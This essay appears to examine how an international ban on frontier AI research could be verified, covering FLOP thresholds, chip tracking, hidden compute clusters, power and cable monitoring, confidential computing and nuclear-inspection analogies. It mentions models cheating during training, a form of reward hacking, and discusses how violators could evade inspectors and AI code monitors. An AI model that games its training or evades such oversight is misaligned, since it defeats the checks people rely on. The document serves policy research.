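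To test whether a penalty for cheating works, a researcher also has to train a model without the penalty for comparison. The run with the penalty is alignment research, but the comparison run is ordinary capability training, so an inspector who read every line of code would find a capability run inside an honest alignment experiment. The model trained with the penalty may even become better at programming, since it spent its training solving problems instead of cheating.

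*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, and several would suit a joint laboratory. For example, the researcher could file a plan in advance that explains why she needs the run without the penalty and what will happen to the resulting model. Scher thinks such plans mainly prevent accidental violations. They also make it harder for a team that runs an unregistered experiment to claim a misunderstanding. However, reviewers may approve a harmful plan, since it is hard to predict where research will lead.

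Logs become more useful as they accumulate. One run without the penalty is a comparison, but forty runs, each with new settings and a higher score, look like an attempt to build a model that programs better. Someone independent has to read the logs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and members could place reviewers in a laboratory in the same way. Scher also suggests having an AI system read all the code and report only possible violations, which would expose fewer secrets. Inspectors would then have to check that the system receives all the code and that nobody has manipulated it.

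Publication also lets outsiders judge the work, but inspectors cannot check what thousands of readers do with it. The laboratory has to address that spillover when it chooses its topics and decides what to publish.

Small diversions of compute would be the hardest to catch. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power in this field. The alignment-only laboratory in the earlier illustration would have 20,000 newer chips. If its auditors could account for 99% of their use, the missing 1% would still equal the full use of 200 chips.

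A cap on the size of training runs would be easier to check because members would not have to judge what each run was for. An H100 performs just under 10^15 operations a second in training if it uses 8-bit numbers and runs at half its peak speed. The laboratory's chips would therefore need up to six days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would be visible even in crude logs. The cap would not prevent small capability experiments, but it would keep the laboratory from quietly building a frontier model.

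### Thresholds and the chips behind them

Checking a limit on capability work is harder still, because a violator can work somewhere that nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues begin with limits that inspectors can count in FLOP:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run |
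| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

The upper limit is low by current standards, since training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, so a joint alignment laboratory could request an exception.

These limits are useful only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register the location, type and number of its chips. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. The rule would affect few hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

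Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is easier because the supply chain depends on a few companies. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory those chips need. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

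Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to fit the FLOP thresholds. The time that a cluster needs to reach a threshold is

threshold / (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Under the same assumptions about speed and 8-bit numbers, this gives:

| Cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 H100s | 28 hours | 117 days |
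| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

An undeclared cluster of 16 chips could thus reach in about a week the level that requires approval, but breaking the ban with it would take a very long time.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^23 next year and 1.1 × 10^23 the year after. The 16-chip cluster, which needs two years today, would need eight months next year, less than three months the year after, and nine days in four years. Soon after that, the model would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and nobody would have to report it.

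The technical body could lower the limits each year, but it could not keep doing so for long. Keeping the same protection would mean shrinking the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips and, before long, home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

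The proposed research ban would slow this progress, but nobody knows by how much. In his 2026 paper, Scher estimates that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. If algorithmic progress also slowed to a tenth of its previous rate, the hundredfold fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take about 42 years instead of just over four. Progress may not slow in proportion to effort, but the calculation shows that the FLOP limits can last only if the research ban mostly works.

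### Checking what the chips and researchers do

Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to find out what the chips are being used for. The simplest distinction is between training a model and running a finished one, which is called inference. Training with current methods requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could connect them with slow cables that allow inference but make large training runs impractical. They could also install cameras and measure power use. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

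Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun parts of it themselves. For example, an operator might say that its chips spent Tuesday training a medical model. Inspectors would take the saved model from Tuesday morning, repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training on their own machines, and check whether they got the same result. Power readings would help show whether the declared jobs account for all of the day's computing. If they account for only 70%, the operator would need to explain the other 30%.

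Inference is harder to police because a capable model can do forbidden research without a large training run. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 could contribute much to building superintelligence this way. The automated studies of 2026 weaken that view. An inspector would have to judge what the model was working on, which raises the problem of the two identical runs again.

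To monitor the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments would track where relevant experts work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for this monitoring to be feasible. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Scher acknowledges that governments could also use these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

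Any party could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agreed unanimously, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which can operate without anyone's permission.

Inspectors could also catch a secret project when it tries to expand. Researchers who had found a better algorithm on a few hidden chips might want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Inspectors there would compare the code with a list of approved methods and could ask where any unlisted method came from. This would not help if the project had enough hidden chips to expand without the monitored cluster.

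### How much could a country hide?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concluded that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. They cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers using public information had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but about a million chips could still be unaccounted for.

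Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it.

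A site of 1,000 H100s could therefore go undetected by satellites and pass the 10^24 limit in 12 days. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the ten-megawatt figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is, they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

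A coalition could verify a higher limit more easily, but it would have to accept a less strict one. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach. Under that limit, however, developers could openly train models with a thousand times more compute than Scher and colleagues would allow.

If inspectors tracked every new chip, hidden clusters would at least wear out. Chips last about four years on average, so a secret stock would lose much of its value unless its owners could replace it. But four years of algorithmic progress at the current rate would make each surviving chip about 80 times as useful for reaching a given capability, which is why chip tracking and the research ban depend on each other here too.

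### Which methods are ready?

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out much of the basic plan. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records that let inspectors confirm how the model was trained. Inspectors would also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. It was a research proposal, and parts of it still need substantial engineering.

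Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, broadened the plan to six types of evidence that would be largely independent of one another:

| Evidence | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | A record of the chip's own activity | Some versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Data that doesn't fit the declared job | Needs new hardware and methods of analysis |
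| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared jobs don't explain | Needs better models of normal use and tamper-proof equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Ready, if someone inside is willing to talk |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and staff | In use, but hard for other countries to check |

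Combining independent sources of evidence makes a violation more likely to be detected. If whistleblowers had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and sensors had a 50% chance, together they would have a 65% chance. But a violator will look for the weakest part of the system, so if inspectors catch 95% of cheating in declared data centres and 20% in hidden ones, most cheating will happen in hidden data centres.

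Baker and colleagues designed their system for thousands of chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Scher and colleagues' proposal, the strictest, therefore needs more precise verification than Baker and colleagues' system aims to provide.

Some of these methods will take years to develop. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and co-authors that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms secure against a capable state that might cheat but would face serious consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the work would still take two to five years. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips could take another one or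 two years, and replacing the chips about four. Until then, inspectors would have to visit in person.

Export controls could provide some practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates physical inspection as established but invasive. A newer method measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, but the reply time doesn't show what the chip is doing.

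Safety institutes could do much of the remaining work without waiting for a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that they fund verification research and join pilot projects. Verification technology would fit well in a joint fund's programme, and rivals may find it easier to work on together than most AI research. Developing it would also give governments more options later, since they can't agree to limits that nobody knows how to check.

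### Inspection without giving away secrets

A company will not let a foreign inspector copy the model it spent billions of dollars to build. Baker and colleagues hope to make copying unnecessary with confidential computing, in which a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data that neither side can read. For example, the company supplies its model and the inspector supplies a secret test. Both examine the program in advance, and the chip outputs only "pass" or "fail". The British institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic for safety tests.

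A determined state could probably hack the existing chips that offer this feature, so Baker and colleagues also propose small clusters, guarded by both sides, that let in a lot of information but let very little out.

Either method works best for questions with a short answer, such as whether a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP. Whether a project counts as alignment research is a matter of judgement. A reviewer may need to read the plan, code and results to decide, which exposes far more of a company's secrets. A joint laboratory can require its own staff to accept such reviews, but competing companies have good reason to refuse them.

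### Is nuclear inspection a good model?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with visiting inspectors, around 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its work shows that rivals will accept intrusive checks on valuable industrial sites. AI chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and large numbers of them need a lot of power. Baker and colleagues took an IAEA framework as the starting point for their own.

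However, nuclear inspectors can often use instruments to distinguish civilian material from weapons material. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to around 5%, while a bomb typically needs around 90%. No instrument can distinguish the two programming runs in the joint laboratory. The IAEA also treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays fixed, while the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. Plutonium can't be copied either, whereas a thief can copy a model onto a few disks and leave the original in place.

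Even nuclear inspection has failed to stop some countries from building weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. Scher and colleagues consider a single misaligned superintelligence as dangerous as a nuclear war, so they could not accept a similar record. A joint alignment fund could accept one, because if one of its ten members cheated, the fund would lose some money but the other nine would still have their research.

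Governments can also choose to limit only what they are able to check. The test ban treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests because they were hard to detect. A coalition could likewise cap only the very largest training runs. That would let a lot of capability research continue, but each member would have a much better chance of knowing whether the others had complied.
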